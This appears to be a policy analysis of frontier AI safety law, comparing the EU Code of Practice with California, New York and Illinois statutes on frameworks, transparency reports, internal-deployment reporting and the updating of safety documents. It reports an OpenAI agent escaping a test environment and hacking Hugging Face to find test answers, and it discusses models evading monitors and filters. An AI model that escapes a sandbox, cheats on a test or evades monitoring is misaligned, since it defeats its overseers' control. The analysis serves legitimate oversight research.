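Both companies have described a review, but only Company B has explained what it means by "adequate", and only Company B has promised that a bad result will stop a release. The statute requires neither the explanation nor the promise. Company A's leaders could review the safeguards, find them weak, release the model anyway and still comply with their framework.

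The Code does make what the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) calls "go/no-go decisions" depend on whether the review finds the risk acceptable. A signatory with Company A's process would have to stop if its leaders judged the remaining risk unacceptable.

### What goes into a transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The required contents depend on the developer's size.

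| Developer | Contents of the report |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Its website and a way to contact it; the model's release date, languages and types of output; its intended uses; general restrictions or conditions on its use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments conducted under the framework, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken to fulfil the framework |

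The basic items are the kind of information found on a product label. The intended uses and restrictions are part of the context a safety case needs, but a smaller developer doesn't have to connect them to any risk.

Large developers must disclose more, though a summary can leave out a great deal. The cyber developer's model, for example, solved 76 of 200 hacking challenges. If the model would carry out an attack without human oversight once someone started it, the risk would fall within the state laws' definition. The developer's report could then read: "We tested the model on 200 hacking challenges, and it solved 76. Two outside organisations also tested it. We added identity checks, filters and monitoring, as our framework requires."

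Those three sentences touch on all the required summaries. They omit the 15-point safety margin and the conditions under which the developer's conclusion would fail, both of which the developer would have to give the AI Office. A reader might not learn that skilled testers got 15% of harmful requests past the filters, although a fair summary of the results should mention it.

The report also depends on the framework, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it conducted under that framework. If the framework provides for a one-day test of whether a model can evade control, the developer need only summarise that test.

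The item on "other steps" can make a report more informative. Company B's framework calls for a written conclusion about the safeguards, so Company B would have to report, at least in summary, that its committee had reached one. A developer can therefore commit itself to publishing some account of its judgement, but only if it chooses to make that judgement a step in its framework.

A system card (or model card) counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so developers don't have to write a separate document. Leading companies already publish a system card with a new model, giving a technical account of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. But the developer doesn't have to mark which passages meet which legal duty. Someone reading a 200-page system card may have to search for the catastrophic-risk results, and may be unable to tell what the law required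 from what the company volunteered.

Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. A long and candid system card is therefore poor evidence that the law requires that much disclosure. The company could publish something much less detailed next time and still comply.

### The duty to give reasons that California dropped

SB 53 once included a limited duty to explain a release. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 text required a large developer to publish "the reasoning behind" its decision to deploy if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk. The developer also had to describe how it reached the decision and any limitations in the assessments it relied on.

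In practice, this duty would have applied only after a developer accepted that its release posed a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A company that had wrongly concluded from poor tests that its model was harmless would have published no reasoning. The Code, by contrast, requires reasons from companies that consider their risks acceptable, which are the companies most likely to be overconfident.

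The July text was also more demanding about evidence. It required "specific detail" about testing procedures, about how the developer judged whether its safeguards worked, and about how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. Where a third party had assessed the model under contract, the transparency report had to cover:

- the results of the assessment;
- how long the third party had access before deployment, and how much;
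- whether it was independent;
- any limits the developer had placed on its work or on what it could disclose.

The enacted law requires only a summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could write "An outside organisation tested the model" whether the test was brief and restricted or thorough.

In July, the committee had proposed that developers also report when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they did in response, and whether they could still shut down a model under their control. The final text's rules for transparency reports do not expressly mention capability thresholds or shutdown, though an honest summary of results would usually reveal that a model had crossed a threshold.

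By September, lawmakers had removed the duty to give reasons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Companies fairly objected that long explanations take work and can expose sensitive information, but the July text already allowed redactions and let a developer reuse an earlier answer if its rationale had not materially changed. For a routine upgrade, the extra burden would probably have been small.

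### False statements and broken promises

The enacted law still puts some indirect pressure on a developer's reasoning, partly by banning materially false or misleading statements. No frontier developer may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework.

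On its plain wording, the ban applies to blog posts, interviews and testimony to legislators as well as to the required documents. The statute defines neither "material" nor "misleading", so it is unclear how much a developer can leave out before a true statement becomes misleading.

Suppose the cyber developer announces that its model "scored 38%, well below our 50% threshold". The score is correct, but the model counts as above the threshold once the developer adds its 15-point safety margin. A prosecutor could argue that the announcement creates a false impression of safety. SB 53 does not require a safety margin, but this possible argument gives the developer a reason to mention the one it uses.

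An exception protects statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believed that a model was safe but had never looked at the tests might not meet the reasonableness condition. A plausible statement that the executive knew was false would not be in good faith.

A developer relying on this exception needs to be able to show why its statement was reasonable at the time. The safest way to do so is to write down the evidence and reasoning before making the statement, which amounts to keeping a private justification. The July 2025 text of SB 53 had no such exception. Adding it weakened the ban, but there is a good case for it. Scientists disagree about what dangerous-capability tests show, and a company that could be penalised for every honest mistake would have little reason to discuss risk at all.

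Even with the exception, saying less is legally safer for developers. A prosecutor could test the claim that "the risk of catastrophe is very low", but would find it much harder to challenge the statement that "we tested the model and applied the safeguards in our framework". The ban therefore makes published claims more reliable, but may also lead developers to make fewer of them. Signatories of the Code don't have the option of saying less, because they have to claim that the risk is acceptable.

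The other source of pressure is the duty to comply with the framework. If Company B released a model without its committee's written conclusion, it would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. Company A has promised only a review by senior leaders, so it could hardly break its framework unless nobody looked at the results. Because a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, companies with careful lawyers may replace "must" with "aims to" and numbers with adjectives.

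Companies also face some pressure to be precise. Customers, employees and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that had published firm commitments before 2026 would have to explain why it was weakening them. But these pressures come mostly from outside California's statute, which sets no minimum level of precision.

### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a kind of minimum by requiring detail on each of the ten topics. This is roughly the requirement for "specific detail" that California removed from its July 2025 draft.

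New York's verb, "handles", may also be slightly stricter than California's "approaches", since it suggests action and not just a way of thinking about a problem. Company A's single sentence about senior leaders may well not be enough in New York. An official could reasonably ask who the leaders are, what they see and what happens if they disagree. But Company A could answer all of those questions over five pages without explaining why its safeguards are good enough.

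New York's stricter wording may also matter outside the state. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises that the New York and California laws are similar enough that a developer can take a single approach to complying with both. If developers publish one framework for the whole country, they will have to write it to New York's standard from January 2027.

New York might also be able to require more information about release decisions without a new statute. Cooley notes that the responsible office in the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, including the power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California gave its agencies no comparable power. However, a New York rule that demanded a full argument for each release would probably face a legal challenge.

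The Illinois law uses the same verbs as California's to describe what developers must do. According to the Illinois General Assembly, large developers must also provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A research group could automatically collect results from many reports and compare them. The law permits developers to use a system card, but the format requirement is in a separate paragraph, so a system card that software can't read would probably not be enough.

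The rule falls short of its stated purpose. Software can check whether a developer reported a score as 38% in one place and 42% in another, but not whether a 38% score makes a model safe to release. Illinois doesn't require the developer to claim that it does.

Illinois also defines deployment slightly differently. All three laws exclude giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. Illinois extends this exclusion to research, so a developer could share a model with university scientists for general research without having to publish a transparency report under that state's law.

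### The earlier bans on releasing risky models

California and New York both came close to enacting a law that would have made the developer's judgement about risk decisive. California's 2024 bill, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. On the same condition, it would have barred the developer from using the model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

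Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A cyberattack counted even if the model only gave precise instructions for it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

A ban on unreasonable risk doesn't by itself require a written argument. But a company that might have to defend a release in court would want to have one, and SB 1047 would have required much of the material:

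- a safety protocol, written before training, with protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care if staff carried them out successfully;
- rules stated clearly enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them;
- records of tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them;
- a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

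SB 1047 would have required the signed statement to include assessments of the nature and size of the harms the model might cause, and of the risk that the protocol might fail to prevent them even if the company followed it. Even the Code doesn't expressly require the second assessment, since a signatory can allow for failing safeguards without separately considering whether its whole method is wrong. SB 1047's main weakness as a source of justification was that the statement was due once a year, not before each release.

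Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not oppose binding rules. In his veto message, which the committee's July analysis quotes, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and called for proactive guardrails.

New York's ban got further, because Governor Hochul signed it. According to Cooley, it applied to any deployment that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model conduct. The ban stayed in the act for about three months, until the March 2026 amendment removed it.

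The amendment also added a requirement to publish a transparency report with each new model. The original act required a safety protocol but no such report. New Yorkers will get more regular information about models, but the law no longer prohibits the release of a model that is too dangerous.

In the findings of SB 53, lawmakers come close to admitting this gap. They wrote that they intended to create transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The New York State Senate repeats the point almost word for word. SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a legal duty. In the enacted laws, due care appears only in the findings, which impose no duty.

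### The five questions applied to the state laws

Measured against the five questions, the vetoed bill comes closer to a safety case than any of the three enacted laws.

| Question | California, New York and Illinois | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer claim that the risk is acceptable? | No | Indirectly: an officer had to sign that the company complied with a law that banned releases at unreasonable risk |
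| Must it give reasons? | Not for a release | Partly: it had to assess possible harms and whether its protocol might be insufficient |
| Must it attach evidence? | Summaries only, and only from large developers | It had to keep detailed test records, but not attach them |
| Must it state what would undo the claim? | No | Partly: its protocol had to describe when it would shut a model down |
| Must it face someone who can reject the claim? | No | Not before release |

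In California, Section 22757.12 requires a "justification" in two situations: when a large developer materially changes its framework, and when any frontier developer redacts a published document. It does not require a developer to explain why it released a model that might help someone build a weapon.

The state laws require a developer to describe any criteria that trigger a revision of its framework, which is the closest they come to requiring it to state what would invalidate a claim. These criteria concern the company's general methods, so a developer could discover that its filters no longer work on a particular model without triggering a revision.

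State officials can sue a developer for making a false statement or failing to follow its framework, and Illinois will add yearly compliance audits. Neither process makes anyone responsible for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

### METR's template for both regimes

A company that operates in both California and Europe can write one framework for both. METR revised its template for this purpose in November 2025, two months after SB 53 became law. The template's key shows whether a passage comes from the Code's specific requirements for frameworks, the Code's more general requirement to describe the developer's processes, SB 53, or none of these.

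Much of the Code's framework is therefore also description. METR interprets the general requirement as covering how a signatory will identify, analyse and limit risk. The Code differs from California's law by adding a few requirements to this description.

| Subject | Under the Code | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Measurable tiers, with at least one not yet reached | Whatever thresholds the developer uses |
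| Release decision | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | A description of the review |
| Tests during development | Chosen trigger points, with a justification | No specific requirement |
| Future models | Forecasts of when they will reach higher tiers | No requirement |

METR notes beside its risk tiers that thresholds are "also in" SB 53, but SB 53's standard differs from the Code's. The Code requires a company whose models already solve challenges that would take a human expert eight hours to add a higher tier, such as the second cyber tier in METR's revised template, which is set at 40 hours. Under SB 53, the company could keep its single eight-hour threshold and report that its models had passed it.

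SB 53 contributes less to the template. METR cites it for the use of national and international standards. METR also borrows from its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers choosing which risks to assess consider whether a model's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. METR omits the statute's condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight, so a developer using the template would consider more cases than California requires.

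METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either regime and does not believe that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels". If a company filled in the gaps and followed the template faithfully, California could not object to the framework because of METR's doubts, provided that it covered the ten topics and the company did not mislead anyone about the risk. The AI Office could object, because the company would still have to justify its claim that the risks were acceptable.

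A combined framework can also make European promises enforceable in California. If the published framework permits a release only when the risk is acceptable, SB 53 requires the company to keep that promise, at least for catastrophic risk. A cautious company could avoid this by giving the AI Office one framework and publishing a less demanding one under SB 53.

The same mechanism could make a safety case legally binding. The August 2025 version of METR's template includes a commitment to write one before internally using a model that can do a day's work of an expert AI researcher. The safety case would argue that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities, and both a governance board and an outside organisation would have to approve it. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires this. But if a large developer put the commitment in its published framework,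 California law would require it to write the safety case and obtain both approvals, until it amended the framework and published its justification for the change.

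## Reports on models used inside the company

A developer must produce a transparency report or a Model Report when it releases a model, but its staff may have been using the model for months by then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A developer may also never release a model, perhaps because it is too dangerous to sell or more valuable as a private research tool.

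A model can be more dangerous inside the company than in public. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies may also let a model edit code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Internal use can also affect people outside the company. According to a California Assembly hearing paper, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an internal safety evaluation in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers.

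*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, April 2025) found that governance of the internal use of AI models appeared to be absent. SB 53, which became law five months later, addresses internal use directly.

### Frameworks and summaries under the state laws

In California, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the statute doesn't define "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many company systems it can reach, or how far the company relies on its output. If 3,000 employees use one model to draft emails while 20 researchers let another run experiments overnight, the email model is used more extensively in the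 ordinary sense, but the research model is probably more dangerous. A developer could define the word in its framework, but California doesn't require it to.

California law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, and the statute doesn't require the office's approval. The requirement covers all the developer's frontier models used internally, including those already on sale.

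As with transparency reports, how much the state learns depends largely on what the company promised in its framework. A company that promised monthly tests of whether its model can evade oversight must carry them out and summarise them, while one that promised a single test a year may have nothing new to report for the other three quarters. Neither has to attach the test results or conclude that its internal use is safe enough, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk appears to cover these reports.

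The $500 million revenue threshold matters more for internal use than for public releases, because a company that uses its best model only internally earns nothing from selling it. A well-funded laboratory with no products and no large parent company could use a frontier model for years without giving California any written assessment of the model's risks.

New York's provisions are nearly identical, and developers must send their summaries to the Department of Financial Services from January 2027. New York's law applies only to models with a link to the state, so it arguably doesn't cover a model trained in Texas and used only by staff in California. Illinois will also require summaries from January 2027, a year before it requires a framework from large developers.

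### A model that never reaches the EU market

The Code's Model Report must describe any internal use, but the AI Office receives the report only when the model reaches the market. By then, the company may already have used the model to help build its successor.

The Code doesn't require a Model Report for a model that never reaches the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that officials would mainly have the developer's framework. Signatories must still assess and limit risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. Officials could therefore know the company's policy and learn of a serious incident without ever seeing the model's test results or a justification for using it.

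All of this assumes that the AI Act covers the model, since the Code cannot extend the Act's scope. Kwon and Casper set out an argument that the Act usually does:

1. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system for its own use.
2. A company that connects a model to tools and internal infrastructure has normally built it into an AI system.
3. Under recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

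If the argument is right, the developer must provide a full Model Report, including a justification, by the time its staff start using the system. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify.

This argument has two serious difficulties. First, Recital 97 also excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only to tidy up meeting notes would fit this exclusion. If a model writes much of the code for the company's next product, the developer could say it is not essential because engineers could have done the work, while an official could reply that the company depends on it in practice. Second, the argument concerns systems put into service in the EU, so it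 may not apply to an American laboratory whose staff use the model only in San Francisco. Until the AI Office or a court settles these questions, developers have little reason to volunteer a Model Report on an unreleased model.

The table shows what a large developer that has signed the Code would owe.

| Document | Model released after six months of internal use | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
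| EU Model Report | Due at release, with a description of earlier internal use | Not due, unless internal use counts as placing the model on the market |
| State transparency report | Due at release | Never due |
| State summaries | Due during the six months, if the developer has assessed the risk | Due for as long as the developer assesses the risk |

### Why officials may not know what to ask

Developers usually release public models in distinct versions because customers want a stable product, but Kwon and Casper note that companies can change internal models continuously. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, even though the company considered each change too small to report. The next quarterly summary may cover the result but would not include the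 underlying data.

Officials also have few independent ways to discover an internal model. Information about it comes mostly from the company, because users, journalists and competitors can't examine it as they would a public model. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators need to know a model's computation, abilities and uses to show that a law applies, but often can't demand that information until they have shown that the law applies. New York's register will identify the large developers but not the models they use internally. By contrast, US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test a new medicine on people.

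One remedy is to base the duties on what a model does, such as working with reduced safeguards or accessing sensitive infrastructure. Another is to start the duties once a company has used a set amount of computation running the model. Kwon and Casper think the first would match the risk better but depend on what companies report about themselves. A computation threshold would be easier to verify, but it could miss a dangerous model that a few researchers used sparingly.

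### What a useful report would contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. This criticism fits SB 53 better than the Code, which requires detailed evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards once a Model Report is due. However, the Code gives little detail about what the description of internal use should contain.

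Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the company. Charnock and colleagues reject the "only" because a model sold to the public can do just as much damage if it also runs the company's training pipeline. They propose four categories of disclosure.

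| Category | Example of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether internal models are far ahead of public ones in an area such as hacking |
| Usage | Whether models typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days |
| Safety mitigations | Whether staff have tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, such as a model changing its own weights |

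Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four disclosures: the behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, the differences between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training pipeline that human experts review. The share of changes reviewed is especially useful because it can be given as a number. It still needs context, since a company whose experts review 95% of 10,000 changes leaves 500 unreviewed, so the proposal also covers how the experts review changes.

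Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report over a section in a system card, because a system card is tied to a model's release and might leave out internal work unrelated to that model.

A developer could answer all of these questions without claiming that its internal use is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues propose something closer to a safety case. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a developer would update its report whenever a change invalidated its published safety case, for example if the model gained a new way to get round its safeguards. A large jump in capability would require a full report. After a quarter with little change, the developer might only need to confirm briefly that the earlier argument still held. This would give the state offices a claim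 to examine without requiring developers to write a long document every three months.

### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A company that describes a new internal model may reveal a major training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators and auditors first and publishing after a short delay. They note that companies already share some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average.

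Public disclosure could also intensify competition. If a company announced that it had moved half of its computing power from serving customers to internal research, its rivals might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping such figures in confidential reports, or publishing only broad summaries where these wouldn't add to the competitive pressure.

Details of a monitoring system could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which generally reveal no specific weakness, and safeguards that catch violations. They would publish only an outline of the safeguards and give the details to trusted outsiders. Sharing the details with outsiders can also make the safeguards stronger. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security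 systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

These replies answer objections to publication better than objections to telling a regulator. A government office that held details of every leading developer's safeguards would be an obvious target for hackers, so the secure channels that Charnock and colleagues recommend would have to be very good. Staff might also avoid investigating a problem if they would have to report what they found. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit from finding weaknesses early. The company as a whole does benefit, but a manager with a deadline may benefit less.

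Fuller reports would also be hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record that others can hold against them. That seems optimistic for internal models, since few outsiders could compare the record with the facts. Charnock and colleagues also call for stronger external oversight, and cite an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

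### Summaries so far and proposed changes

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a confidential portal through which developers can file their California summaries. No public count of the filings appears to exist. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a large developer on the default schedule should have filed about three times by early December, assuming it had assessments to summarise. Cal OES must publish a yearly report from January 2027, but a California Legislature analysis describes that report as covering safety incidents, so it may not mention the summaries. New York and Illinois have not yet begun to require summaries.

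The Hugging Face incident has increased pressure for stronger rules. SB 53 did not cover the incident, an omission that Senator Wiener called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, August 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would apply much more directly to internal use. They include independent testing throughout training and development, more transparency about AI systems that automate AI research, and state authority to limit AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopted the testing proposal, outsiders would examine a model while only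 the company's staff were using it.

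## Updating the documents and explaining the changes

An argument that a model is acceptably safe can become wrong after release, so the Code requires signatories to keep their Model Reports and frameworks up to date and to record what they changed and why. California has a comparable rule, but only for frameworks.

### When a developer must reopen a Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification of the model's risks. The European Commission's text gives five examples of such grounds, which could arise for the cyber developer as follows.

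| Ground for an update | Example |
|---|---|
| A failing condition listed in the report occurs | Testers get more than 15% of harmful requests past the filters |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools change | The developer gives the model much more computing time per task |
| Customers use the model or build it into products differently | A utility connects it to the software that runs its substations |
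| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | A rival's comparable model takes part in a failed attack on a bank |
| The tests or the assessment turn out to be outdated or inaccurate | Researchers publish a much better way to draw out hacking ability |

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Because the rule also covers similar models, a developer may have to reopen its report because of events at another company.

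Developers must monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether an update is necessary. The Code's suggested methods include bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), feedback from users, and searches of public forums and known malware. A developer that sells its own products built on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, for instance by adding a tool, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

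A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip this regular update if:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report;
- it will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every identified risk.

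Even under these exceptions, a developer must respond when its justification fails. If attackers find a way around the safeguards of an unchanged model, the developer still has to reopen the report. But an older model can drop out of the six-month cycle once its developer sells a better one, even if millions of people still use it.

### A failed condition in the cyber-offence example

Suppose that two months after the cyber developer releases its model, an outside evaluator finds a way of phrasing harmful requests that gets 30% of them past the filters. One of the developer's failing conditions was more than 15% getting through, so the developer must update the report.

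An attacker still needs six successful requests before the fifth blocked one. The chance of that was about 0.14% when 15% of requests got through, and it is about 4.7% now that 30% do. Doubling the filters' failure rate has made a successful attack more than 30 times as likely.

If the developer no longer considers the risk acceptable, it can't leave the model on sale unchanged while it writes this up. It might begin by suspending accounts after two blocked requests, which cuts the attacker's chance of success to about 0.4% but locks out a larger number of honest customers. It could then retrain the filters until skilled testers get only 10% of harmful requests past them. With the improved filters, it could return to suspending accounts after five blocked requests, and the attacker's chance would be about 0.015%.

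All of these figures still assume that attempts are independent. The developer has reason to doubt this, because the evaluator's phrasing can be reused. An update that corrected the percentage but kept the assumption would repeat the original mistake.

The updated report must be based on a new full risk assessment, although the developer can reuse any parts that are still appropriate, such as its analysis of biological weapons risks. The report must also contain a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" it changed. A good entry might read, "An evaluator got 30% of harmful requests past our filters. We retrained them, and testers now get 10% past." An entry such as "Revised the safeguards section after new test results" also describes how and why the report changed, but officials would learn very little from it.

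The AI Office must get access to the update within five business days of the company's final approval. The period starts with that approval, not with the evaluator's discovery, so executives who took two months to sign the update could still meet this deadline. But they might have failed to finish it within a reasonable time.

California would probably not require a new transparency report, because retraining a separate filter may not modify the model at all.

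### Yearly reviews of the framework

The evaluator's discovery could also affect the cyber developer's framework. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. One of the Code's examples of such grounds is a safeguard that has become materially less effective. If the framework treats filters and monitoring as sufficient for any model at the cyber tier, the developer has to reconsider that rule for all of its models.

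In the assessment, the developer considers whether its methods suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed the framework, and records any breaches and the reasons for them. If similar breaches could happen again, it must plan how to prevent them.

A signatory must give the AI Office any updated framework, along with a changelog, within five business days of approving it. The Code doesn't expressly require the signatory to hand over the assessment, so officials may have to ask for the list of breaches.

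SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. New York's amended law contains the same duties, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

The justification matters because the lawful way for a developer to drop a promise in its framework is to rewrite the framework. Yet the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define "material modification", though it defines twelve other terms, including "property" and "model weight".

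If Company B lowered the standard that its safeguards must meet before a release from 99% to 95%, the change would surely be material. Suppose it instead changed the rule that its safety committee "must conclude" that the safeguards meet the standard, so that the committee "will consider whether" they do. Company B might call this change editorial, but the model could then be released even if the committee concluded that the safeguards did not meet the standard.

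Because Company B has 30 days to publish a change, it could lower its figure on March 1, release a model under the new rule on March 2, and publish the change with its reasons on March 31. A prosecutor might argue that the previously published version still bound the company on March 2, but the statute doesn't settle this.

### How companies have explained past changes

Companies were revising their frameworks before any of these rules applied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some changes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A company may have good reasons for such a change, such as learning that the original commitment was badly designed. It may also have changed its public text but not its practice. But without a changelog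 or stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has improved its framework or backed away from a commitment.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, which allowed the study to trace 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who carried it out, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision (a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy of the text) would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

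| Change | What the company wrote about it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (2026) dropped a promise not to release high-risk models and will now release them if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft (2026) will discuss improvements to its framework every 12 months instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
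| OpenAI (2025) replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Nothing, in a changelog of twelve items | Silent |

The Microsoft change also suggests that regulation can lead a company to conduct reviews less often. Both California and the Code require at least one review a year. Microsoft had promised two, and it cited its regulatory obligations to explain the change.

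The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Its strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and its lenient version does not. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, while xAI published none for the other four. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes:

- strict rate: (118 silent + 134 partially announced) ÷ 392 = 64%
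- lenient rate: 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

An announcement that covers only some of the changes to a document can mislead readers. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 the company removed the 2x figure and replaced the 2020-2024 baseline with "historical rates", but its announcement described the definitions of its thresholds as "sharpened".

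A long explanation can still leave out most of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally, but 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent under the strict reading. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less. A redline marks every edit. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's prose accounts left two of them silent under the strict reading.

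Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. When those additions are counted, the share falls to just under half of all material changes, so the 75% figure alone does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, too close to show a real difference. Companies therefore seem to have mentioned the subject of a commitment about as often when they weakened it as when they strengthened it, but to have been less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they weakened it. This need not be deliberate. Zhu suggests that changelog writers may be keener to describe new measures.

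### How reliable the figures are

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for most of the classification, including that of Anthropic's own policies. Zhu wrote the rules and decided the disputed cases. The later checks also used Claude models, and no other person classified the changes independently.

In a sample of 50 commitments, two further models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Their agreement scores of 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect, were below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The overall strict rates were closer, at 52% and 55% for the sample compared with Zhu's 58%.

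The strict rate of 64% is more robust than the lenient rate of 30%. During the rechecking, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced. Counting by section of a framework instead of by commitment lowers the rates to 49% and 20%.

Eight pairs from six companies are too few for finer comparisons. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. This difference is no sign that the law made companies more open, but it doesn't rule that out. The study also covers only published accounts, and the changelogs that signatories give the AI Office may be more complete.

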